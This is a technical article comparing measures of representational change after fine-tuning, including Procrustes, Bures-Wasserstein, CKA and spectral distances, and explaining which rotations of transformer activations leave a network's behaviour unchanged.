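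Peyré calls the coordinates of z "latent Gaussian coordinates", and *Adapted Optimal Transport between Filtered Gaussian Processes* (2026) likewise treats z as noise that drives both Gaussians. The paper calls the formula a "Procrustes representation", which is easy to confuse with the Procrustes distance between activations.

The cloud with variances 4 and 1 has variances 1 and 4 after a quarter turn. The square roots of the two covariances are diagonal matrices with entries (2, 1) and (1, 2). The best U is the identity, which leaves a squared difference of 2. Rotating the turned cloud back by 90° would reduce the difference to zero, but the formula doesn't include that operation.

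Removing the effect of orientation requires a further minimization over rotations of activation space. *Dynamical Optimal Transport with so(d)-Invariance* (2026) does this for Gaussians with the means removed. The result is the Euclidean distance between the square roots of the two covariances' eigenvalues, with each list sorted by size. This distance is zero for a pure rotation, whatever the angle. The extra minimization can change the answer because the plain Bures-Wasserstein distance depends on how one covariance is rotated relative to the other.

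### Normalised Bures similarity and CKA

A Procrustes distance is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the activations. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports distances of 632 to 1,471 in three image classifiers after a change of basis that was not a rotation. These distances were 23% to 30% of the largest possible value, √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖²), which occurs when XᵀY is zero.

Normalised Bures similarity (NBS) removes scale in a different way:

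NBS = ‖XᵀY‖₊ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖).

It runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 if Y is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of X. Harvey and colleagues show that it is the cosine of the Riemannian shape distance, an angle between two configurations of points after the best rotation. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026) uses that angle to compare networks. NBS also separates the Procrustes distance into two parts. If r and s are the root-mean-square lengths of the activations before and after fine-tuning, then

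squared Procrustes distance = (r − s)² + 2rs(1 − NBS).

*PRISM* (Lin and Sun, 2026) proves an identity of this form for any rotation, including no rotation. It uses the unrotated version by default because fine-tuned models inherit the base model's coordinates. A change of orientation adds to the mismatch in that version, but applying the best rotation would remove that contribution.

CKA uses the same matrix XᵀY but squares its singular values:

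CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖).

Rotating or uniformly rescaling one model's activations changes neither score. CKA gives more weight than NBS to the directions with the most variance. Merging the four inputs into two points removes the entire difference between harmful and harmless requests, which lay along the diagonal with a tenth of the total variance. This lowers NBS to 0.949 but CKA only to 0.994.

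In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) derived the general pattern. They replaced one principal component of a dataset (its projection onto one principal axis) with noise of the same variance, then compared the result with the original. NBS falls roughly to the remaining components' share of the variance, and CKA falls roughly to their share of the squared variances. If a dataset has two components with 90% and 10% of the variance, replacing the smaller one gives an NBS of about 0.90 and a CKA of about 0.99. Their measurements on recordings from five monkey experiments fitted these predictions.

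Cloos and colleagues also generated synthetic data by starting from random noise and adjusting it to maximize its similarity to the recordings. Maximizing CKA could bring the score close to 1 before the synthetic data captured the low-variance components, and in one dataset a classifier still decoded the task less accurately from the synthetic data than from the recordings. Maximizing a score based on the Procrustes angle captured those components at much lower scores. In the dataset where they mapped the possible combinations of scores, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse. If fine-tuning changes features with little variance, a CKA near 1 could therefore hide the change. Cloos and colleagues found no threshold for a good score that held across measures and datasets, so a Procrustes score or an NBS also needs a baseline.

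Harvey and colleagues trace the disagreement to geometry. CKA corresponds to the straight-line distance between normalised Gram matrices, and NBS to the Bures distance between them. Continuing a straight line past a Gram matrix can produce a matrix with negative eigenvalues, which cannot be the Gram matrix of any set of activations. They recommend judging case by case whether the Bures geometry is better.

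They also derived limits on how far the two scores can diverge. If K and L have ranks k and l (the numbers of directions in which each set of activations varies), then

CKA/√(kl) ≤ NBS² ≤ min(k, l) · CKA.

These limits are loose. With a CKA of 0.9 and both ranks equal to 10, they allow any NBS from 0.3 to 1, and with ranks of 1,000 the lower limit drops to 0.03. In the paper's simulations, the two scores for the same pair of matrices could differ by a factor of two or three.

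Much tighter limits hold if one takes the square roots of the Gram matrices before computing the cosine between them. Call that cosine C. Harvey and colleagues show that

1 − NBS ≤ 1 − C ≤ √(1 − NBS²),

with equality on the left if the two Gram matrices commute. An NBS of 0.9 therefore puts C between 0.56 and 0.9. For high similarities, the factor of √2 from the previous section gives a better limit, 1 − C ≤ 2(1 − NBS), which raises the lower end from 0.56 to 0.8. Letrouit and Manole (2026), in *Sharp Stability of Brenier Potentials and its Link to Poincaré Inequalities*, recover the equivalence behind that factor from a more general inequality.

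But published CKA scores use the Gram matrices themselves, so these tighter limits don't apply to them. A reported CKA score doesn't determine the Procrustes distance, which has to be computed from the activations.

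## How can rotation be separated from other change?

Separating a rotation from other change requires both feature covariances and a record of which activation belongs to which input. The record is needed because a pure rotation and a real rearrangement can produce the same pair of covariances. The test below uses the covariances and the record to compare four distances, all computed from the same centred activation matrices, X and Y.

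From here on, B is the Bures-Wasserstein distance, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the feature covariances of the base and fine-tuned models. Their eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, are λᵢ and μᵢ.

### Four distances from the same activations

D is the raw displacement, B the distance between Σ₁ and Σ₂, and P the Procrustes distance. The fourth, the spectral distance E, compares only the sorted eigenvalues:

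E² = Σ (√λᵢ − √μᵢ)².

All four calculate the gap between X and Y in the same way, but they allow different adjustments to Y first.

| Distance | Adjustment allowed to Y | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | ‖X − Y‖²/n |
| B | Mixing the inputs | min over U of ‖X − UY‖²/n |
| P | Rotating the features | min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖²/n |
| E | Both | min over U and Q of ‖X − UYQ‖²/n |

As before, U and Q are orthogonal matrices, with U n-by-n and Q d-by-d. The rows for B and P restate the duality from the previous section. The row for E needs a proof, which follows below.

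In *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*, Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018) classify alignment problems by what is known in advance. Finding the rotation when the pairing of points is known is a Procrustes problem, and finding the pairing when the rotation is known is an optimal transport problem. They knew neither, so they searched for both together. In fine-tuning, the pairing is known because the same input produces one activation in each model, so only the rotation is unknown. P is therefore the natural distance for this question, since B discards the known pairing.

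### Why the distances have a fixed order

A minimization that may use an adjustment, but need not, can never end up with a larger result than one without it. It follows at once that

D ≥ B ≥ E and D ≥ P ≥ E.

It remains to show that the fourth row of the table really equals the spectral distance. The singular value decomposition writes X as V₁S₁W₁ᵀ, where V₁ and W₁ are orthogonal and S₁ is zero except for the singular values sᵢ = √(nλᵢ) on its diagonal. Likewise, Y = V₂S₂W₂ᵀ, with singular values tᵢ = √(nμᵢ). Choosing U = V₁V₂ᵀ and Q = W₂W₁ᵀ gives

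X − UYQ = V₁(S₁ − S₂)W₁ᵀ.

Its squared size, divided by n, is Σ(√λᵢ − √μᵢ)², so the minimum is at most E².

No other choice does better. Multiplying out ‖X − UYQ‖² leaves ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice a trace, which in the coordinates of the singular vectors is

tr(XᵀUYQ) = Σ sᵢtⱼGᵢⱼHⱼᵢ,

where G = V₁ᵀUV₂ and H = W₂ᵀQW₁ are again orthogonal. Each product GᵢⱼHⱼᵢ is at most the average of Gᵢⱼ² and Hⱼᵢ². The squared entries in any row or column of an orthogonal matrix sum to one, so these averages act as weights that match singular values of X with singular values of Y, with a total weight of at most one for each. The best such matching pairs the largest with the largest and continues down the list, because if a ≥ b and c ≥ e, then ac + be exceeds ae + bc by (a − b)(c − e). The trace is therefore at most Σsᵢtᵢ = nΣ√(λᵢμᵢ), which gives E² exactly. This bound is von Neumann's trace inequality.

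E is also the smallest value of B that can be reached by rotating one cloud. Salmona, Delon and Desolneux (2023) derive the solution to this minimization explicitly in *Gromov-Wasserstein-like Distances in the Gaussian Mixture Models Space*. The best rotation lines up the principal axes of the two clouds in order of variance, and the transport map then stretches or shrinks the rotated cloud along each axis.

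### Five changes to four inputs

Neither B nor P is always larger, as the previous section's examples showed. The next example uses four inputs, with activations (2√2, 0), (−2√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2), to show how all four distances respond to a change. The variances are 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, as in the cloud rotated in the previous section.

| Change to the activations | D² | B² | P² | E² | 1 − P²/D² |
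|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90° | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Exchange (2√2, 0) and (0, √2) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Stretch the first axis by 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Halve the first axis, double the second | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Stretch the first axis by 1.5, then rotate by 90° | 15 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 93% |

In the exchange, two inputs each move a squared distance of 8 + 2 = 10, and averaging over all four gives D² = 5. B is zero, as in the earlier exchange. We compute P from the cross-covariance XᵀY/n, which has rows (2, 1) and (1, 0.5). This matrix is symmetric with eigenvalues 2.5 and 0, so its singular values add up to 2.5 and P² = 5 + 5 − 2·2.5 = 5. This equals D², so rotating doesn't reduce the distance. The exchange has changed how the inputs are arranged relative to each other. The input that began at (2√2, 0) was 5.7 from the one at (−2√2, 0), and it is now 3.2 away.

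B is therefore positive for the harmless rotation and zero for the exchange, which is the wrong way round for a test of rearrangement.

Halving one axis and doubling the other is an even harder case for B. This rescaling and the 90° rotation both turn variances of 4 and 1 into variances of 1 and 4, so they produce identical covariance matrices. B² is 2 and E² is 0 for both. No statistic that depends on Σ₁ and Σ₂ alone can distinguish the rescaling from a pure rotation. P², which uses the pairing, is 2 for the rescaling and 0 for the rotation.

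### Reading the four numbers together

The table below lists the main patterns. Activations from a real network won't give exact zeros or equalities, so the patterns are limits to compare the measured values against.

| Pattern | Reading |
|---|---|
| D = 0 | No activation has moved. |
| P = 0, D > 0, B > 0 | A pure rotation has turned the cloud. |
| P = 0, D > 0, B = 0 | A pure rotation has left the covariance as it was, for example a half turn or a turn among directions of equal variance. |
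| B = 0, P > 0 | Inputs have changed places within a cloud that has the same shape and direction. |
| E = 0, B > 0, P > 0 | The list of variances is the same, but a rotation cannot account for the whole change. Inputs have changed places, or variance has passed from some directions to others. |
| P = E > 0, D > P | A rotation has accompanied stretching or shrinking along the principal axes. |
| D = B = P = E > 0 | The cloud has stretched or shrunk along its principal axes, without changing their order by variance. |

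D and P are enough to separate rotation from other change. The share of the squared movement that a single rotation explains is 1 − P²/D². It is 100% for a pure rotation and 0% if no rotation brings the two sets of activations closer together. B also shows whether the cloud of activations as a whole has a new shape or direction, and E shows whether the variances themselves have changed.

E also allows a finer division of the movement:

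D² = (D² − P²) + (P² − E²) + E².

None of the three parts can be negative. A rotation removes the first. The third is the least movement needed to change the eigenvalues, and the second is everything else, such as inputs changing places. The parts are 14, 0 and 1 in the last row of the five examples, and 0, 5 and 0 in the exchange.

*PEFT-Arena* (2026) applies a similar comparison to 20 fine-tuned checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, with measurements at eight points inside each. One of its main measures is the Procrustes residual, P divided by the root-mean-square length of the base activations. It also reports the raw residual and the improvement from the rotation as controls, to separate the movement of individual activations from distortion of the distances between them.

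The share that a rotation explains measures how well a rotation fits the change, so it can be above zero even when fine-tuning rotated nothing. For example, the four inputs from the earlier sections are at (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1), and doubling only their first coordinate stretches the cloud without rotating it. Because the stretch is at an angle to the principal axes, it tilts the cloud, and turning the cloud part of the way back reduces the gap. D² is 2.5 and P² is about 1.98, so a rotation "explains" 21% of the movement.

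Even when the share is high, the remaining change can be important. Suppose fine-tuning merges the same four inputs into two points, as in the first section, and also turns the cloud by 90°. D² is then 9.5 and P² is 0.5. The rotation explains 95% of the movement, yet harmful and harmless requests now have identical activations. The remainder is small because all four distances count squared movement, and the lost distinction lay along a direction with a tenth of the variance. A researcher who cares about a particular distinction has to test for it directly, for example with a probe refitted after the rotation.

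A small P means that a suitable rotation of the activations exists, but it does not show that the rest of the network has compensated for that rotation. Lin and Sun bound the difference in loss between two models by the sum of a term for the activations and a term for the output weights applied to them. The rotation that gives P minimizes the activation term, but it also affects the weight term and may make it larger.

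A rotation in d dimensions also has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, more than eight million when d is 4,096, so it should be fitted on one set of inputs and scored on another.

### Comparing clouds without a shared space

Researchers may lack paired activations because they stored only the covariances or want to compare models on text from different users. Ordinary transport doesn't need pairs, but it does need shared coordinates. *Gromov-Wasserstein Distances between Gaussian Distributions* (2021) describes ordinary transport's sensitivity to rotation as an important limitation for matching shapes or word embeddings. Salmona and colleagues illustrate this by rotating a copy of 150 points on a spiral. The ordinary Wasserstein distance between the original and the copy changed with the angle, but the Gromov-Wasserstein distance did not.

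A Gromov-Wasserstein distance compares relationships within each cloud instead of positions. In the inner-product version, one draws two points x and x′ from the first cloud, with partners y and y′ in the second, and looks for the coupling that makes their dot products agree as closely as possible:

IGW² = min E(x·x′ − y·y′)².

A distance that compares only the dot products within each cloud needs no shared coordinates, because rotating a cloud leaves its dot products unchanged. The clouds can also have different numbers of dimensions. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) treats searching jointly for a pairing and a rotation as a middle ground between this distance and ordinary transport. *An in depth look at the Procrustes-Wasserstein distance* (2025) also describes the joint search as a compromise, since it ignores rotations but still compares the points directly.

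For centred clouds, multiplying out the square gives

IGW² = tr Σ₁² + tr Σ₂² − 2 max ‖C‖²,

where C is the cross-covariance that the coupling produces. For two Gaussians, the largest possible ‖C‖² is Σλᵢμᵢ, and the distance becomes

IGW = √(Σ (λᵢ − μᵢ)²).

Dandapanthula and colleagues call this formula the Gromov-Bures-Wasserstein distance and credit it to Salmona and colleagues. Like E, it is zero exactly when the two lists of eigenvalues agree. But it compares variances, while E compares standard deviations, so it gives more weight to directions that already vary widely. The two measures can therefore rank changes differently.

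E comes from maximizing the sum of the singular values of C, and the Gromov-Bures-Wasserstein distance comes from maximizing the sum of their squares. Normalised Bures similarity and CKA differ in the same way. Salmona and colleagues give an example with two sets of three points in the plane where the two criteria lead to different couplings. For centred Gaussians, however, the two criteria share at least some solutions.

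Dandapanthula and colleagues also use their distance to average several covariances. In one example, two clouds each have variances of 100 and 10, with long axes 75° apart. The average under their distance keeps these variances because the distance ignores rotation. The Bures-Wasserstein average is smaller and rounder, with variances of about 60 and 29. If the covariances of several fine-tuned models differed by rotations, averaging them under the Bures-Wasserstein distance would shrink and round the result in the same way.

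Dandapanthula and colleagues mainly extend the theory to clouds that are not centred. Dot products depend on the position of the origin, so a shift in the mean can change the distance. In one dimension, moving a Gaussian of variance 1 from a mean of 0 to a mean of 1 gives a distance of √3, but moving it from −1 to 1 gives zero, because a reflection undoes the move. In several dimensions there is no general closed formula when both means are nonzero, so they derive upper and lower bounds and tighten the upper one with a numerical search over rotations. That search can stop too early. In one example, two clouds are 180° rotations of each other, so the true distance is zero, but a search that starts with no rotation stays at a squared distance of 4.

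### The comparison of language models

Dandapanthula and colleagues applied the uncentred distance to BERT, an older language model with 110 million parameters, and 23 distillations, which are smaller models trained to imitate it. The distillations have 2 to 12 layers and 128 to 768 coordinates per layer. They embedded 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news articles with each model, fitted a Gaussian to each set of embeddings, and measured its distance from BERT's. The bounds were tight, with a gap of at most 1.5% of the upper bound for the reviews and 3.65% for the news. Each comparison took at most 6.2 seconds. Some of the smaller distillations preserved BERT's distribution almost as well as the larger ones.

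They then compared the distances with CKA. CKA measures similarity, so the two should be negatively correlated. The correlation was negative but not strong, at −0.504 for the reviews (p = 0.014) and −0.198 for the news (p = 0.365). With 23 models, the second is too weak to distinguish from no relationship. Some disagreement is expected because CKA uses the pairing of inputs and ignores the mean and overall scale, whereas the uncentred distance uses the mean and scale and ignores the pairing. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters most. It also provides little evidence about fine-tuning, since the distillations didn't start from BERT's weights and most of them have a different width.

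A second experiment represented 120 artificial users only by the eigenvalues of the covariance of their post embeddings. Each user had 400 posts drawn from scientific papers, news or film reviews. Clustering the users into three groups by these eigenvalues nearly recovered the original groups, even when each user was randomly assigned an embedding model with either 384 or 768 coordinates. With a single embedding model, it recovered them perfectly in all ten repetitions. Eigenvalues therefore carry information about content. But the mean embedding alone also recovered the groups perfectly in all ten, so the experiment doesn't show that eigenvalues add anything to the mean.

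Measures that ignore both coordinates and pairing can miss changes that matter when studying fine-tuning, because the list of eigenvalues doesn't show which input has which activation, or which direction has which variance. In the five examples above, E and the Gromov-Bures-Wasserstein distance are zero for the rotation, for the exchange, and for the change that halves one axis and doubles the other. If fine-tuning reduced the variance along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, and increased it along an unrelated direction by the right amount, the eigenvalues could stay the same.

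Eigenvalues and principal axes are also not enough to repair a probe. Salmona and colleagues' solution matches the axes of the two clouds by rank, but each axis can point either way, because flipping it doesn't change the covariance. Two axes therefore leave four rotations that align the clouds equally well, and 4,096 axes leave 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. Choosing among them requires further information, such as the pairing of inputs that the Procrustes distance uses.

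## When does rotating activations leave a network's behaviour unchanged?

Rotating a layer's activations leaves a network's behaviour unchanged if the weights applied to them can undo the rotation before anything else acts on the individual coordinates. In a linear network, the weights can always do this. Real networks also contain nonlinear functions, normalisation steps and skip connections, each of which restricts the rotations that the weights can undo.

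### Nonlinear functions between layers

Most networks apply a fixed function to each coordinate after multiplying by the weights. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) are the values just before a ReLU, and the next weights are (3, 1). ReLU turns the last two points into (0, 0), so the four outputs are 7, 5, 0 and 0.

A quarter turn before the ReLU changes the first two points to (−1, 2) and (−2, 1), which the ReLU then changes to (0, 2) and (0, 1). The first point is now twice the second, so the first output must be twice the second too, and no choice of next weights can restore 7 and 5.

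Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear maps can be applied before such a function and undone after it. For a function σ, these are the matrices A that have a partner B with σ(zA) = σ(z)B for every z, since the next weights can undo B. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, A can only reorder the coordinates. For ReLU, A can also multiply each coordinate by its own positive number, because multiplying by a positive number has the same effect before ReLU as after it. Rescaling single coordinates is not an orthogonal transformation, so reorderings are the only rotations that can be undone exactly after either function.

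To test this, Godfrey and colleagues transformed one layer of a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy, froze the network up to that layer, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The classifier lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

They also joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another that had started from different random weights. When the join could only reorder neurons and rescale their activations by positive factors, the combined network came within 10 percentage points of the originals' accuracy at all but one layer. With an arbitrary affine map at the join, it nearly matched their accuracy. The exact symmetries of ReLU therefore explain much, but not all, of the difference between independently trained networks.

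### One rotation for the whole residual stream

A transformer's residual stream can be rotated in far more ways without changing the network's behaviour, because the nonlinear functions never act on the stream's own coordinates. Each block reads the stream through a normalisation step and a weight matrix, applies its nonlinear functions, and adds the result to the stream through another weight matrix.

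Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, used this to compress language models. They rotated the stream onto its principal axes and then deleted the coordinates with the least variance. Their proof that the rotation itself changes nothing applies to models with RMSNorm, a normalisation that divides each activation by its length, up to a constant. It follows an activation x through the network:

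1. The embedding matrix, which turns each token into a starting vector, becomes W_embd Q, so the stream starts as xQ.
2. Rotation preserves length, so normalising xQ gives the old normalised activation multiplied by Q.
3. Each matrix that reads the stream becomes QᵀW_in. The product QQᵀ cancels, and the block receives the same numbers as before.
4. Each matrix that writes to the stream becomes W_out Q. The block adds zQ instead of z, and the stream becomes xQ + zQ = (x + z)Q.
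5. The output head, which turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token, becomes QᵀW_head and gives the original scores.

RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and this step does not commute with a rotation. Multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix and setting them all to one solves this. *QuaRot* (2024) does this before rotating language models so that they can run with 4-bit numbers. The folded weights still fit the original architecture, so training could reach them. The exception is a model that uses a single matrix as both embedding and output head, because folding the last gains into the head would also change the embedding.

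Normalisation is also why rotations, rather than all invertible maps, are the natural class for a transformer. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) considers idealised networks in which any invertible change of the stream's coordinates gives an exactly equivalent network. In a transformer with normalisation, a map that stretches some directions more than others changes the relative lengths of activations, so dividing by length gives results that no longer match the original network's. Only rotations and a uniform rescaling of the whole stream still leave behaviour unchanged.

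LayerNorm, the older alternative, first subtracts the average of an activation's coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. For example, the activation (1, −1) has an average of zero, so the subtraction leaves it unchanged. A quarter turn sends it to (1, 1), which the subtraction reduces to (0, 0).

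Ashkboos and colleagues avoid the problem by converting the model from LayerNorm to RMSNorm. They build LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the embedding and the writing matrices, and fold its gains into the reading matrices. A model that keeps LayerNorm during fine-tuning can compensate exactly only for rotations that map the all-ones direction to itself or its negative. This restriction is small, removing 4,095 of the more than eight million free parameters of a rotation in 4,096 dimensions.

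Other parts of a transformer also have symmetries. In an attention head, which controls how much each token draws on the others, the value vectors carry the content the head passes on. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) mentions that the output matrix can undo any invertible change to these vectors. Queries and keys affect the result only through their dot products, so *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) can rotate both together without changing the attention scores.

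Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes that in these models, only rotations within each pair leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

| Source of the activations | Changes that other weights can undo exactly |
|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | One rotation and one overall rescaling, shared by all layers |
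| Residual stream with LayerNorm | The same, if the rotation keeps the all-ones direction on its axis |
| Values in an attention head | Any invertible linear map |
| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | Among rotations, only those within each pair of coordinates |
| ReLU units in a feedforward block | Reorderings and positive rescalings of single units |

The table may not be complete. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) describes a method that searches for other changes that preserve a network's output, including nonlinear ones that depend on the data, and applies it to parts of pretrained Pythia language models.

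### Skip connections and frozen weights

The residual stream cannot be rotated at one layer alone. Each block adds its output to the stream, so both must use the same coordinates. If the stream carries xQ₁ and a block adds zQ₂, their sum is generally not a rotated copy of x + z.

Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a separate rotation for each block because the principal axes differed from block to block. They therefore had to insert an extra matrix, Q₁ᵀQ₂, into the skip connection between neighbouring blocks. An ordinary transformer has no such matrix, and the added matrices could not be folded into existing weights.

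We can check the rotations fitted to a fine-tuned model by comparing them across layers. If fine-tuning had only rotated the residual stream and adjusted the weights to compensate, the best rotation would be the same at every layer, at least in the directions where the activations vary. If the rotations differ between layers, some of the change in the activations came from something else, even if the Procrustes distance is small at each layer.

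Frozen weights restrict compensation further. Many fine-tuning methods leave the embedding matrix unchanged, but the symmetry requires it to become W_embd Q. A vocabulary normally has many more tokens than the stream has coordinates, so the embedding vectors span the whole space, and W_embd Q = W_embd only if Q is the identity. Freezing the embedding matrix alone therefore rules out every exact, compensated rotation of the stream, and so does freezing the output head or any other matrix that reads from the stream with full rank.

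Methods such as LoRA, which freeze the original weights and add a trainable matrix of low rank r to some of them, face a similar limit. To undo a rotation Q, the reading matrix W_in must change by (Qᵀ − I)W_in. If W_in has full rank, this change has rank r or less only if Q leaves all but at most r dimensions of the stream fixed.

These limits concern exact compensation. Rotating activations among directions that the frozen weights barely use would change the output only slightly. If all the weights can change, fine-tuning could rotate the activations and compensate exactly, but whether it does so is an empirical question.

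### Identical outputs without a rotation

We can also start from two models with identical outputs and ask how their representations must be related. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies this question for a family of models that includes standard language models and classifiers. In these models, each input x has a final representation f(x), each label or token y has an output vector g(y), and the probability of y given x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)).

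As in a linear network, multiplying the representations by an invertible matrix A and the output vectors by its inverse transpose leaves the outputs unchanged. Nielsen and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that proves the converse. If two models give the same probabilities for every input and label, and their representations and output vectors span the space, then their final representations differ by an invertible linear map, which need not be a rotation.

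The Procrustes distance can therefore be positive even when the network's function is unchanged. In the previous section, stretching the first axis by 1.5 gave a squared Procrustes distance of 1, and rotation explained none of the movement. If the next layer divided its first weight by 1.5, the output would be exactly the same as before.

If the output head is frozen during fine-tuning and its output vectors span the space, A must be the identity. A fine-tuned model with the same output probabilities as its base must then also have the same final representations.

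Normalisation also limits how the models can differ. After RMSNorm, and before the gains, all final activations have the same length, so if the inputs are varied enough, two such models with identical outputs can differ at that point only by a rotation. They can differ by more just before the normalisation, because RMSNorm discards the length of each activation. Two models could have final residual streams of very different lengths, and a large Procrustes distance between them, yet give the same predictions.

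Output distributions are rarely identical in practice, but they can be close. Developers often encourage this during fine-tuning by penalising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. KL divergence averages the difference in log-probability between two models, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small KL divergence does not guarantee similar representations, even up to an invertible map.

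Their construction permutes the output vectors and moves the matching clusters of inputs so that each input keeps its most likely label, though the order of the less likely labels changes. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models put nearly all the probability on the same label, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, but it doesn't change the representations.

Suppose two models score three labels for the same input. One gives the logits (scores before conversion to probabilities) s, s/2 and −s/2, and the other gives s, −s/2 and s/2. Doubling s from 10 to 20 raises the squared distance between the logits from 200 to 800. But it reduces the KL divergence from about 0.067 to 0.0009, because KL divergence gives almost no weight to disagreement about labels to which the first model assigns very low probability.

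The construction is a worst case, and a fine-tuned model starts much closer to its base than two arbitrary models are to each other. But the problem also occurs outside artificial examples. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that some models that performed about equally well had substantially different representations, apparently through a similar mechanism.

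Closeness in logits does provide a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, measure the mean squared difference between two models' centred logits, d²_logit, and prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²_logit/(mμ).

Here m is the dimension of the final representation, and μ is the smallest variance of the first model's logits along any of the m directions in which they vary. With m = 1,000 and μ = 1, a squared logit distance of 100 guarantees a mean canonical correlation of at least 0.9. The guarantee becomes weak if the logits vary very little in even one of these directions. Invertible linear maps also leave mean canonical correlation unchanged, so a high value doesn't show that the Procrustes distance is small.

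The 2026 paper also shows that if every label has probability at least τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would then guarantee only that the squared logit distance is below about 23,000.

Nielsen and colleagues then trained small student networks to imitate a larger teacher network by minimising either KL divergence or a logit distance. The logit-trained students' representations were closer to a linear map of the teacher's than the KL-trained students' were. On an image dataset with labelled attributes, linear classifiers could still read the attributes from the logit-trained student's representations, but had extremely low accuracy on the KL-trained student's.

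### A rescaling that similarity measures do not ignore

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* tests common similarity measures on pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function. It multiplies each neuron's activation in three pretrained image classifiers by a random factor between 0 and 2 and adjusts the weights to compensate, a positive rescaling that ReLU allows. The test compares the activations just before the output layer, using 25,000 images and 50 random rescalings per network.

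The table compares the Procrustes results given earlier with those of other measures. Distance correlation measures statistical dependence between the two sets of activations, representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the ranking of distances between inputs, and soft-matching distance pairs up neurons without rotating them.

| Measure | Value if nothing changes | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
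|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1 | 0.908 | 0.902 | 0.935 |
| Normalised Bures similarity | 1 | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.956 |
| Distance correlation | 1 | 0.908 | 0.954 | 0.970 |
| RSA | 1 | 0.841 | 0.908 | 0.958 |
| Procrustes distance, share of maximum | 0 | 30% | 29% | 23% |
| Soft-matching distance | 0 | 21.9 | 60.7 | 32.2 |

None of these measures showed that the two networks were equivalent, although the networks' outputs differed by at most 0.001. The computed Gromov-Wasserstein distance was zero, but only because the numerical solver failed.

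A base model and a fine-tuned one can therefore have a CKA of 0.9 and still compute the same function, at least if they are ReLU networks. Even so, that score is high compared with the 0.36 to 0.54 measured between classifiers of different designs, or the 0.01 to 0.06 between a trained classifier and an untrained copy. Normalised Bures similarity has a higher floor, and was still 0.26 to 0.29 after the images were shuffled to break the pairing.

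Random factors closer to 1 would make these effects smaller. The author imposed the rescaling, so the test doesn't measure how often training produces one.

Basic canonical correlation analysis would have ignored the rescaling because it ignores every invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues thought this too permissive. Whether a measure should detect a rescaling depends on its purpose. The next layer can undo the rescaling exactly, but a probe trained before the rescaling, or a new one trained with noise, may perform differently.

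### Why the coordinates are still not interchangeable

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that individual coordinates of the residual stream have a special role, which they should not have if every rotation of the stream gives an equivalent transformer. In a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes took extreme values. If features were spread along random directions, the coordinates would be roughly Gaussian, with a kurtosis (a measure of heavy tails) of 3. The actual kurtosis was far higher, but it fell almost exactly to 3 when the researchers rotated the activations at random.

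To find the cause, they replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that doesn't depend on the coordinates, but the heavy tails remained. Rotating all the weights of that model barely changed its loss, so the trained network did not rely on its original coordinates, even with the rounding errors of real hardware. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks learned as well as the original, and the heavy tails disappeared from the stream.

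This left Adam, the standard training algorithm, as the most likely cause. Adam scales each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so its updates depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Later experiments support this explanation. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a LessWrong post, a small language model had no special coordinates when trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its estimates in rotated coordinates, which effectively eliminated the extreme activations.

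Two models related by a compensated rotation behave identically but may respond differently to further training. Plain gradient descent would keep them rotated copies of each other, but Adam generally would not.

Individual coordinates can also carry meaning. Godfrey and colleagues counted the units in image classifiers that respond to a recognisable concept. Rotating the activations reduced the count in a standard ResNet-50, but not in a version without the ReLU at the layer they measured. In ConvNeXt, which also has no ReLU there, the count rose. These results fit the idea that elementwise functions give individual coordinates their meaning.

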